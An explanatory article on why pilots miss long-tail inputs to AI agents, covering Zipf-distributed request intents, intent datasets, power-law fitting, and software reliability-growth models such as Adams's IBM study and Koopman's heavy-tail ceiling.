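# Long-tail inputs and rare-case failures in AI agents

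## What is the long tail of inputs, and why does a pilot miss it?

The long tail of inputs consists of the requests, documents and circumstances that an AI agent encounters only rarely. Each is a small share of the agent's work, but there can be so many that together they make up a good part of it. For example, an online shop might use an agent for customer service. A customer writes that a water bottle arrived dented. The agent looks up the order, checks the return policy, asks the customer to confirm, and refunds the money through the payment system.

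An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent similarly, as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools for taking "discretionary actions". The actions are discretionary because the model picks which tool to call and when, without following a path written in advance.

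*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop of roughly this kind, with 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's records. A written policy sets out what the agent may do. For instance, customers can return or exchange a delivered order only once. The software enforces some rules, such as rejecting a payment method that is not on the customer's account. Other rules appear only in the policy, and the model has to apply them correctly without help from the software. The work quickly gets complicated. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, a customer wants returns, an exchange and refunds for five items from a single order. The return window turns out to be 45 days, not 30, so one of the items is refundable after all. The payment system then returns the status "processing" for the first refund, so the agent has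 to check later whether the money went through.

Before the shop trusts its agent with everybody, it runs a pilot, a limited trial on a small number of real or realistic cases. Say the pilot takes 500 requests and the agent handles 490 of them properly. The shop is pleased and moves the agent to production: full live use, with whatever customers and other systems send. Production brings 50,000 requests a month, a hundred times the pilot. (Real projects vary a lot in scale. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 systems in pilot or production; 43% of the systems served hundreds of users a day, and 26% served anywhere from tens of thousands to more than a million.)

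The failure rate is the share of all cases that fail, whatever the reason. Here it is 10 in 500, or 2%, and at that rate the shop should expect 1,000 failures a month in production. A failure type is a group of failures with one cause, which one fix can remove. Suppose six of the ten failures were refunds to bank accounts, where the agent told the customer that the money had gone through when the payment system had only returned the status "processing". One instruction to check the status again would remove all six. The other four failures might have four separate causes. Some causes may lie outside the model. In *CARE*, a paper on customer-service agents for a food-delivery business, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) separate the model's own errors from defects in its tools and written procedures, and send those defects elsewhere for repair.

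### Heads, tails and Zipf's law

Requests can also be grouped by purpose, usually called intent, using a list with entries such as "change delivery address" or "return an item". The few intents that come up all day are the head, and the many rare ones form the long tail.

There is no natural boundary between head and tail, and the size of the tail depends on how finely one categorizes requests. The shop has hardly any tail if it uses twenty broad intents, but with fine enough categories every message is unique. It makes sense to put two requests in different categories if the agent should handle them differently. For example, a return paid for by card and a return paid for half with a gift card and half with a card that has since expired share an intent, but they require different refunds.

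Most people's intuitions about rarity come from bell curves. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of adult men as an example. Most are near 180 cm, and the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. After you have measured 500 men, the height of the next one is unlikely to surprise you. On a bell curve, only about 0.3% of values are more than three standard deviations from the average, so a trial that misses them still covers nearly all cases.

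City populations are distributed differently, with a few very large cities and many small places. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. Kinds of request can follow the same pattern, with a few that are very common and many that are each rare.

A distribution like that is heavy-tailed, meaning its rare kinds are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the total. *The Image of the City Out of the Underlying Scaling* (2012) gives statisticians' stricter definition, which requires a tail heavier than that of an exponential distribution. In an exponential distribution, each further step cuts the frequency by the same factor. A shop's list of request kinds is finite, so the looser sense is more useful for agents.

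The simplest heavy-tailed pattern is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Zipf, who studied it in word counts (Newman credits Jean-Baptiste Estoup with the earlier observation). Under Zipf's law the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k. The second most common kind turns up half as often as the first, the tenth a tenth as often. To get actual shares, one divides by the sum of all the fractions. If the shop receives 1,000 kinds of request, then

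share of kind k = (1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 1 ÷ (7.49 × k)

and the most common kind makes up 13.4% of requests.

| Rank of the kind (k) | Share of requests | Expected in the 500-request pilot | Expected in a month of 50,000 | Chance that the pilot contains none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% | 67 | 6,680 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 1.34% | 6.7 | 668 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.134% | 0.67 | 67 | 51% |
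| 500 | 0.027% | 0.13 | 13 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.013% | 0.07 | 6.7 | 94% |

These figures are for an imaginary shop, and measured traffic may not follow the law closely, but they illustrate the shape of the distribution. The ten most common kinds of request account for 39% of the total, the next ninety for 30%, and the remaining nine hundred for 31%. The rarest kind will probably not appear in the pilot, but it appears nearly seven times a month in production.

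### Three meanings of "edge case"

Engineers tend to call anything in the tail an edge case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature on self-driving cars, where the term is used heavily, and reported that a unified definition is hard to find. People use the term for at least three different ideas.

One is rarity in real traffic. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. They measure rarity against the full-scale fleet. An edge case happens often enough across all the cars to be a problem, but the designers have not provided for it. The shop's thousandth kind of request fits that description well.

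Another sense is distance from the training data. By 2026 Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher in self-driving safety, had moved to this sense. A slide in Koopman (2026), *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, reads, "If the AI is not trained on it, it's an edge case." By this definition, it doesn't matter whether people think of the case as rare. Inputs can be far from the training data in different ways. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) separates new objects in a scene of familiar appearance from familiar content whose whole appearance has changed. For the shop, the first would be a new sort of request in ordinary prose, and the second would be an ordinary return request that arrives as a photograph of a handwritten letter.

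The oldest sense, used by software testers, is an extreme or boundary value. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026), which scores language models on how well they analyse program logic, includes exact thresholds among its edge cases, such as x = 10 where the usual condition is x > 10. The last permitted day of a return window is another such threshold.

A request can be any one of these without being the others. A customer who asks for her refund in rhyming verse has sent something the shop may see once a year, but language models' training data contains a lot of verse, and her order, amount and date are all ordinary. When the shop launches a new loyalty credit, hundreds of customers ask about it in the first week. Those questions are frequent and the sums ordinary, but the model's training data contained nothing about the scheme. Similarly, *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) tested an image-recognition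 system on objects such as traffic cones, which are common on roads but resembled nothing in its training data. The largest gift card the shop sells is an extreme value, but it may be a best-seller at Christmas and appear in every test the shop has written.

A bigger pilot catches more of the rare inputs. It helps much less with the loyalty credit, which would show up in a pilot of any size that ran after the launch, and it doesn't help with the gift card, because a tester can write down the boundary values in an afternoon without any customers. The shop also can't easily judge how far an input is from the training data. Pan and colleagues found that 70% of deployed agents rely on prompting off-the-shelf models without further training, and a company that buys a ready-made model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on.

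For an agent, an edge case is best defined as an input that is rare or has too few examples in the system's training or testing. An input is not an edge case just because it is odd or contains an extreme value. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a strange object far from the road is an anomaly but causes the car no trouble. Similarly, a bizarre signature under a plain refund request is odd but causes the agent no trouble.

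To find out whether rare cases cause most of an agent's failures, one has to count how often an input occurs without first looking at whether the agent failed on it. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that, equipment defects aside, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. That may be a healthy attitude for a safety engineer, since it rules out the excuse that a situation was too unusual to count. But this definition can't be used to test whether edge cases cause most failures, because it attributes every such mistake to an edge case in advance.

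### What a fair pilot leaves out

This section tests the claim that even a pilot drawing requests at random from real traffic misses most of the rare kinds, simply because each one is unlikely to be drawn. Companies may also pick easy cases for a pilot, but that is a separate problem, which random sampling would fix.

In the Zipf example, a random pilot of 500 requests contains on average about 210 of the 1,000 kinds. Roughly 153 of the 500 requests come from the 900 rarest kinds, in proportion to their share of production. But 153 requests can cover at most 153 kinds, and some of them repeat, so more than 750 of the 900 never appear. The kinds missing from the pilot make up about 29% of production, or some 14,700 requests a month.

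On average, a pilot that samples traffic at random has the same failure rate as the traffic itself, rare kinds included. The pilot becomes misleading when the shop fixes the failures it found and tests again on the same requests. Suppose the agent mishandles one kind in fifty, spread evenly from the most common to the rarest, and each for a different reason. That makes twenty bad kinds, and the pilot will include about four of them and produce around ten failures. The shop fixes all four, runs the same 500 requests again and gets a perfect score. The remaining sixteen or so cause some 290 failures a month in production, although the second run would lead the shop to expect none.

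Software testers have long called this the "pesticide paradox". Koopman, Kane and Black explain that a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Koopman had already warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if the tail of surprises is heavy enough, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make a vehicle acceptably safe. Jiang and colleagues choose training conversations for their agents on a related premise, that sampling in proportion to traffic would underrepresent rare scenarios.

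The average can also mislead when a few rare cases account for most of the cost. Koopman illustrates this with a lottery. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will probably not include a single $1 million prize, and the odds of the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million per ticket. Anyone estimating payouts from that sample would leave out the prizes that people play for. For the shop, the equivalent might be refunding an entire wholesale order to the wrong account. Even with a fair sample, the most likely number of such errors in a 500-request pilot is zero.

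This arithmetic covers which kinds of input a pilot contains, not how an agent will do on the others. A new clerk who has never seen a return split between a gift card and an expired bank card may well work it out from the policy, and a good model may too. The risk also depends on how many different causes the failures have. If the twenty bad kinds all failed for the same reason, any one of them would reveal it and a single fix would correct them all. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the more pessimistic view that each rare problem is different in kind and that patching one won't fix the others. If that is true of agents, the shop's perfect second run is very weak evidence of reliability, and it is weaker still if agents fail more often on rare kinds than on common ones.

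## How uneven is the mix of requests that companies' agents receive?

The mix of requests in published customer-service data is very uneven. The most common intent typically accounts for 9% to 18% of requests, and the rarest listed intents for a fraction of a percent. The share of traffic in the tail is harder to determine, because researchers tend to drop the rarest requests or group them together, and because it depends on how they define the intents.

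### Customer-service requests

One of the few measurements from live chatbots comes from Colombia. In *One System to Rule them All*, Vasquez-Correa, Guerrero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) collected 506,823 requests made over a month to 28 chatbots at companies in finance, insurance, health care, retail and other industries. They found 11 intents that at least four of the chatbots shared. These covered 38% of the requests, and the researchers labelled the other 62% "others".

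The 62% in "Others" doesn't measure the size of the tail, because that category contains every intent shared by fewer than four chatbots and could include one bank's most common request. The other 38% is not much like the shop's refunds, since greetings, farewells and yes/no answers made up 70% of it. Greetings alone were 17.8% of all requests. Still, frequency varied widely even among the intents that several companies listed, with 90,130 greetings and 256 negative comments.

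A list closer to the imaginary shop's comes from the Chinese online retailer JD. *The JDDC Corpus* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,024,196 after-sales conversations between JD's customers and human service staff. A classifier sorted every customer query into one of 289 intents. The most common, warranty and return policy, made up 9.2% of queries, about 27 times its share if all intents were equally common. Zipf's law would put the top intent at 16%, so the head of this distribution is flatter than the imaginary shop's.

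The classifier was right 93% of the time. Its 7% error rate hardly matters for an intent with 9% of the traffic, but for an intent with 0.01%, the queries wrongly assigned to it could easily outnumber the ones that belong there. The classifier also can't find an intent that isn't on its list.

*Intent Induction from Conversations for Task-Oriented Dialogue Track at DSTC 11* (Gung, Shu and colleagues, 2023) gives a full count for every intent that was kept. DSTC 11 was a competition, partly for programs that discover intents in transcripts. In the conversations it used, participants acted out calls to insurance, banking and finance companies, following scenarios and adding requests of their own. The organizers describe the skew as similar to that of real requests, but it must partly reflect the scenarios they chose.

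| Data | Intents on the list | Share of each if all were equal | Most common intent | Rarest intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian chatbots | 11, plus "others" | – | Greeting, 17.8% | Negative comments, 0.05% |
| JDDC | 289 | 0.35% | Warranty and return policy, 9.2% | – |
| DSTC11 insurance | 22 | 4.5% | Get a quote, 13.0% | Report a car accident, 1.3% |
| DSTC11 banking | 29 | 3.4% | Check balance, 16.7% | Ask about credit score, 0.27% |
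| DSTC11 finance | 39 | 2.6% | Apply for a loan, 13.9% | Buy stocks, 0.31% |

The last column leaves out the rarest intents because Gung and colleagues dropped any with fewer than four examples. In a collection of about 1,500 labelled requests, that excludes anything much below 0.3%. The imaginary shop's rarest kind of request, at 0.013%, would almost certainly have been dropped.

### Evened-out test sets

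The DSTC11 conversations are skewed, but their test sets are much more even, as is common. In the banking conversations, customers check a balance 251 times and ask about a withdrawal limit 21 times, while the test set has 30 balance examples and 20 withdrawal-limit examples. The finance conversations include five requests to buy stocks, and the test set has 22.

Gung and colleagues have good reasons to balance their data across intents. Identifying a rare intent may matter as much as identifying a common one, and annotating more conversations turns up rare examples very slowly, while collecting them directly guarantees that there are enough. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) describes a large set of computer-generated customer-service dialogues from the company Bitext that is also balanced across intents.

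The trouble starts when someone reads the average score on such a test as a forecast. Imagine an agent that gets every withdrawal-limit question wrong and everything else right. It fails 4.9% of the banking test but only 1.4% of the requests in the conversations. An agent that fails only on balance checks does the reverse, with 7.4% in the test and 16.7% in the conversations. The remedy is to report failures by intent and weight them by traffic:

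production failure rate = sum over all intents of (share of traffic × failure rate on that intent)

This works only for intents that the test includes. Eleven of the 29 banking intents have no test examples, so an agent could fail on all eleven and still get a perfect score. Together, those eleven make up 9% of the labelled requests.

### What people and agents ask language models

General-purpose assistants get a wider range of requests than a shop's agent does, but the published categories for their requests are also much broader. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of OpenAI's usage data, puts 77% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 under three topics: practical guidance (29%), seeking information (24%) and writing (24%).

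This mix changes quickly. Writing had fallen from 36% to that 24%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that after a new image generator came out in April 2026, requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages worldwide, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The mix also depends on whose messages are counted. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), based on Australian conversations in the public WildChat logs, puts writing at 33% and practical guidance at only 15%. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

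*ProAgentBench* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help unprompted, sorts 7,222 real interactions with language models into 15 named categories. Looking up information and answering knowledge questions account for over 55% of the interactions, while functional testing appears twice and error correction once. Another 40 interactions fit no category, and they could include more rare kinds than the named categories do.

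The tail looks far longer when requests aren't grouped into categories. According to Google's *Our approach to Search*, Google has never seen 15% of each day's searches before. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) reports that the figure was 25% in 2007 and has been 15% since 2013. Google's John Mueller had expected language models to raise it, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* quotes him as finding it "still hovering around that number".

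Google doesn't explain on its page what counts as the same search. If it goes by exact text, many of the new searches are old questions in new words, and an agent that can answer one phrasing can usually answer another. The count can also leave out old searches that need new answers, such as "return policy" the day after a shop changes its policy.

Agents' own searches are similarly varied. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. Of the distinct queries, 38% occurred only once. The 100 most frequent queries made up only 1.5% of all requests, compared with at least 30% under Zipf's law.

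### Conversation length

Requests can also be unusual in length, since two customers with the same intent can need very different amounts of work. The most extreme published figures come from Chai, an app on which people chat with fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) counted the messages in 531,044 conversations on a single day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000.

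With a tail like that, the average is nearly useless because a few very long conversations can change it a lot. Irvine and colleagues averaged only conversations of 100 messages or fewer. This cutoff is reasonable for comparing two chatbots, but it excludes the conversations in which an agent is most likely to run out of room for earlier messages.

Conversation lengths look less extreme in company data, since people don't chat with their bank for fun. JD's conversations average 20 turns and none has more than 83. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles card deliveries for the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. Customers sent at most two messages in 37% of its conversations and eight or more in 11%. A shop's agent is probably closer to Nubank's than to Chai's, so it may receive a long tail of intents without a long tail of conversation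 lengths.

### Does the tail follow a power law?

Irvine and colleagues say their conversation lengths follow a power law, which means that the probability of a value x is proportional to x^−α, at least above some minimum, where α is a constant called the exponent. For intents, x would be the number of requests an intent receives. Zipf's law is the case α = 2. If the k-th most common intent gets C/k requests, where C is a constant, then C/x intents get at least x requests. That count falls as 1/x, so the probability that an intent gets exactly x requests falls as 1/x².

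The traditional check for a power law is to plot frequency against size on logarithmic axes. A power law x^−α then appears as a straight line with slope −α, so people look for a line and read off the slope. A straight line is weak evidence, because other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal (where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve), can look nearly straight over the range that a modest dataset covers. In *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) suggest that everyone has seen a plot of "a completely curved line pretending to be a power law".

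The slope can also be badly wrong when the data do follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with α = 2.5 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the histogram, which gave an estimate of 1.5. Under that estimate, about 10% of values would be more than a hundred times the minimum, when the true share is about 0.1%. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* likewise calls such fits potentially "grossly erroneous".

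Clauset and colleagues recommend three steps instead.

1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, meaning the value of α that makes the observed data most probable. For n whole numbers at or above a minimum m (about six or more), a good approximation is α ≈ 1 + n ÷ (sum of ln[x ÷ (m − ½)] over all the values). The minimum also has to come from the data, and they choose the one that gives the closest fit.
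2. Measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted curve. Then generate many artificial datasets from the curve, fit each in the same way, and count how many have a larger gap than the real one. If 10% or fewer do, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal, to see which makes the data more probable.

On the same artificial numbers, maximum likelihood gave 2.49. Step 1 isn't enough by itself, because the method assumes a power law and returns an exponent for any data. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) points out that the fit can be very bad if that assumption is false. Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 real datasets that people had thought followed power laws, and some passed while others failed. A pass means only that the data are consistent with a power law. Corral and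 colleagues note that the procedure can reject even data that a computer generated from a true power law, because of how it picks the minimum.

Irvine and colleagues drew a line with a slope of −1.8 through their plot of the Chai data, as an illustration and not as a tested fit. A power law with that slope predicts that conversations of over 5,000 messages should be about six times rarer than those of over 500, but by their own percentages they are about twelve times rarer. The DSTC11 banking counts don't follow Zipf's law closely either. From the 251 requests for the most common intent, balance checks, the law predicts 25 requests for the tenth most common intent and 9 for the last, but the actual counts are 65 and 4. On logarithmic axes, the counts form a curve that bulges in the middle and drops at the end, but 29 intents are too few to settle what kind of curve it is.

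The formula mostly doesn't matter for planning a pilot. The shop needs to know how much of its traffic consists of rare requests, and it can count that directly. The formula does matter for extrapolating to requests that nobody has seen yet, because a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in the estimate.

### How labelling changes the tail

A more serious objection is that the long tail of intents is an artefact of the labels, because its size depends on how narrowly people define each label.

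How uneven the mix of requests appears depends on how they are grouped. In the DSTC11 competition, the teams' programs found between 6 and 80 intents in the same 1,000 banking conversations, where human annotators had settled on 29. In one search log, 38% of the distinct queries occur only once, but when Ning and colleagues sorted a sample of its sessions into three broad purposes, 89% were fact-seeking. *From High Recall to High Utility* (Viswanathan, Rossello and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cisco uses a language model to extract customers' intents from its business records. The raw list has many duplicates, and some entries are much broader than others, so further software has to merge them. That software's settings help determine how many rare intents are left.

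Labels can also be unreliable when there are only a few to choose from. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its automatic labels for how people use the chatbot. Only 35% of the conversations labelled as people expressing themselves were labelled correctly.

With the original 29 labels, the DSTC11 banking data have a clear tail of 17 intents that each make up less than 2% of the requests and together make up 18%. The 29 labels could also be merged into five sensible-sounding groups.

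| Merged group | Intents merged | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information | 6 | 326 | 21.7% |
| Opening, closing and updating accounts | 7 | 321 | 21.4% |
| Branches and cash machines | 5 | 315 | 21.0% |
| Transfers and deposits | 5 | 313 | 20.8% |
| Cards, cheques and disputed charges | 6 | 228 | 15.2% |

The tail is no longer visible, and the distribution is nearly flat. A manager who saw only this table would conclude that the bank receives five kinds of request, all common, and that a pilot of 100 would include many examples of each.

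But merging the labels doesn't change the requests themselves. Eight of the 1,503 are questions about cash-machine fees, so a pilot of 100 requests drawn from the same mix has a 59% chance of containing none. With the merged labels, such a pilot would still show about 21 requests under "branches and cash machines", which would hide the absence of fee questions. Successfully directing twenty people to the nearest branch is poor evidence that the agent can look up a fee.

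No dataset has a single true tail, and comparing the tails of two companies means little if they drew up their lists differently. Rare situations can still be real, though, and a company can separate requests by whether the agent should handle them differently. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of customers who all want better "visibility" but need different help. Someone running a network wants to spot slow connections, while a security team wants to detect threats.

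This rule also merges some labels. Updating an email address, a phone number and a street address may well be one operation on three fields. Finding a branch, finding a cash machine, and asking for a branch's hours or other details could all be one lookup. Merging these labels leaves 24 kinds of banking request. Fifteen of them are still below 2% each and together make up 15% of the total. Someone who knew the bank's software might merge more labels, or split "dispute a charge" into several kinds with different rules and deadlines.

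A company needs to know its own tools and policies to apply the rule, so a ready-made list of intents is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

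## When do rare cases cause most of the failures?

Rare cases cause most of an agent's failures if the agent does enough worse on them to make up for their small share of the traffic. Let q be the share of requests that are rare, e_t the error rate on those requests (t for tail) and e_h the error rate on the common ones (h for head). The rare requests contribute q × e_t to the overall failure rate, and the common ones contribute (1 − q) × e_h. The rare ones contribute more when

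e_t ÷ e_h > (1 − q) ÷ q

Suppose the shop receives 100,000 requests and 20% of them are rare. The threshold is then 80 ÷ 20, or 4, so rare requests cause most of the failures if the agent's error rate on them is more than four times its rate on common requests. If the agent gets 1% of the common requests wrong and 10% of the rare ones, its error rate is ten times as high on the rare requests. It fails on 800 common requests and 2,000 rare ones, so the rare requests account for 71% of the failures.

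As rare cases get rarer, an agent has to fail on them much more often, relative to common ones, for them to cause most of its failures. In the DSTC11 banking conversations, intents that each accounted for less than 2% of requests together made up 18%, so an agent would have to fail on them more than 4.6 times as often as on the rest. If rare cases make up 5% of requests, it would have to fail on them more than 19 times as often. At that share, an agent that fails on 6% of common requests will have more common failures than rare ones, even if it gets every rare request wrong.

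Now suppose the shop cuts the error rate on common requests from 1% to 0.2%. Common failures drop from 800 to 160, while rare ones stay at 2,000. Total failures fall by 23%, but the rare share rises from 71% to 93%. A manager who knows only that 93% of failures come from rare requests therefore can't tell whether the shop has neglected those requests or handled the common ones well.

If the agent were equally good at common and rare requests, rare requests would cause 20% of the failures, the same as their share of the traffic. They can cause most of the failures only if the agent's error rate on them is much higher. One reason to expect this is the way engineers repair software.

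### Repair removes the frequent faults first

A fault is a defect that causes failures, and engineers usually find a fault sooner if it causes failures more often. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate how much the remaining faults contribute to the failure rate. Suppose a fault makes a fraction λ of requests fail, and engineers fix it after its first failure. The chance that the fault survives t requests is about exp(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t requests is about λ × exp(−λt).

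That contribution is tiny for a frequent fault, because engineers have almost certainly fixed it, and for an extremely rare one, because it hardly ever causes a failure. It is largest when λ = 1/t, so after 10,000 requests, the faults that contribute most are those that occur about once in 10,000 requests.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Failures per million requests before any repair | Chance that the fault survives 10,000 requests | Expected failures per million requests after that |
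|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99% | 1 |

An agent with one fault of each kind starts with 1,111 failures per million requests, and the most frequent fault causes 90% of them. After 10,000 requests, it has about 47 failures per million, and almost none come from that fault.

After t requests with every failure fixed, a single fault adds at most 1 ÷ (2.718 × t) to the failure rate, so N faults together add at most N ÷ (2.718 × t). The imaginary shop's agent mishandled twenty kinds of request. After the 500-request pilot, the limit is about 1.5%, and the rate in the example was about 0.6%. If the shop kept fixing faults through a month of 50,000 production requests, the limit would fall to about 0.015%, or about seven failures a month.

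This requires engineers to notice every failure and fix it immediately, without breaking anything else, while the mix of requests stays the same. Real projects fall short on all of these. If a fault has to cause ten failures before anyone diagnoses it, the limit is ten times higher. Agents can also fail without raising an error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one personal assistant whose failures of this kind went unnoticed for up to 60 days. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) found that the triggers of failures in a large operating system changed over the two years after its release. New models can also undo old repairs. Pan and colleagues report that they can break agents' existing workflows, which forces some teams to keep old models running alongside new ones.

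### Adams's study of IBM software

Early evidence on rare faults comes from Ed Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. He examined the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarizes his data by how often an average user would run into each fault.

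| Average time before one user meets the fault | Share of all fixes | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups account for 62% of the fixes but only 3% of the failures. The two most frequent groups account for 1.4% of the fixes and 54% of the failures. The rarest group makes up between 31% and 34% of the fixes in each of the nine products.

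Most of the faults were rare, but a few frequent faults caused most of the failures, so rare cases did not dominate from the start. If IBM had fixed only the four most frequent groups, about 9% of the faults, it would have removed 85% of the failures. All the remaining failures would then have come from faults that one user meets once in 158 years or less often. Those faults still matter to a company with many customers, because a fault that one user meets once in 5,000 years causes two failures a year across 10,000 users.

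A rare fault can involve a common input, though, because a very common operation may fail only when several conditions coincide. Adams's figures count both kinds of fault together. He also found that most failures came from faults introduced by earlier fixes.

Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should sample a program's uses in proportion to how often people need them. They calculate that this lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests that aim to cover every path through the code. They were advocating a development method built on such sampling, and their measure counts every failure as equally bad. But their point applies to agents too, since a team that starts by looking for unusual requests may spend most of its effort on faults that few people will encounter.

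### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Repair works well on the faults Adams studied because a few of them caused so many of the failures. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) considers a case where no fault causes a large share of the failures. In its example, self-driving cars meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and are tested for a billion miles.

His first case has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The cars meet each type about ten times during testing, so the engineers see practically all of them and, with luck, fix them all.

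In his second case there are 100,000 types of surprise, each occurring on average once every 100 billion miles, so a surprise occurs about once every million miles. In a billion miles of driving, the cars encounter about 1,000 of these types, or 1%. After the engineers fix those, the other 99,000 still produce a surprise every 1.01 million miles, an improvement of about 1%.

This is the heavy-tail ceiling. Engineers can't tell which case they are in from the failure rate alone, since both start at one surprise per million miles. If they fix nothing until the end of testing, they will record about 1,000 surprises in either case, but in the first the same 100 types keep coming back, while in the second almost every surprise is new.

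The same arithmetic applies to the shop. Suppose its agent fails on 1% of requests and the shop fixes every failure that occurs in a month of 50,000 requests. With 100 equally common failure types, the failure rate falls to about 0.007%. With 100,000 types, the shop makes about 500 separate repairs and the rate falls only to 0.995%.

Koopman's example is a thought experiment, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Bishop and Bloomfield had already described the extreme version, in which a program has infinitely many infinitely small faults and no amount of testing and correction changes its failure rate. Real faults vary in frequency, so early repairs usually help a lot, and progress stalls only when many very rare faults remain.

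The shop could escape the ceiling if its 100,000 kinds of failure came from only 100 misunderstood rules that it could correct. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* recommends something similar for cars, using observed driving to work out whole classes of unusual situations. But Koopman has since warned that retraining a car's software on an edge case may not fix even that case. Telling the agent explicitly to check a refund's status again seems easier to get right, though the shop would still have to test that the agent does it.

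### What causes agents' failures in production?

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here measures how rare the failing inputs were. They sort failures by cause, so they can't show directly whether rare cases cause most of them. They do show that agents also fail in many other ways.

Pan and colleagues found three recurring problems in interviews with 20 teams. Seven teams had incomplete tests and relied on expert review while they built better ones. Five saw more errors as tasks grew more complex, especially when the tasks mixed different kinds of data. Five had trouble connecting their agents to older systems with security and compliance rules. Incomplete tests could well miss rare inputs, but these counts of teams don't show how many failures such inputs cause.

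*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen ways that systems built on language models fail, and only one is unfamiliar input. The list doesn't include how often each one happens, so we can't use it to work out what share of failures unfamiliar input causes.

Many failures come from the connections between an agent and other software. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, analyzed 385 faults from 40 public code repositories. The most common root causes were data schema mismatches (28.0%), where one component sends data in a form another doesn't accept, and dependency drift (21.9%), where changes in outside software break the agent. Either could occur during an ordinary task, such as a refund request.

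*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 user-reported failures of open-source models, similarly attributes the main reliability problems to environment, configuration and deployment rather than to the models themselves. A company that uses a provider's hosted model avoids some of these problems, but it still has routine restarts and shutdowns, which interrupt common and rare requests alike. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether these interruptions break agents that are otherwise running correctly.

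These studies probably overstate the role of integration. Shah and colleagues counted faults, not failures, and Adams's data show how different the two can be. Of the 385 faults Shah and colleagues counted, 234 came from frameworks, the toolkits for building agents, and only 37 from finished applications. *When Agents Fail* (2026) similarly relies on developers' reports, including 951 posts about building agents. A developer may well post about a crash, but a customer who receives the wrong refund won't report it on GitHub. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which compares failures in research papers with those on GitHub, warns that differences between sources may not reflect how common the failures are.

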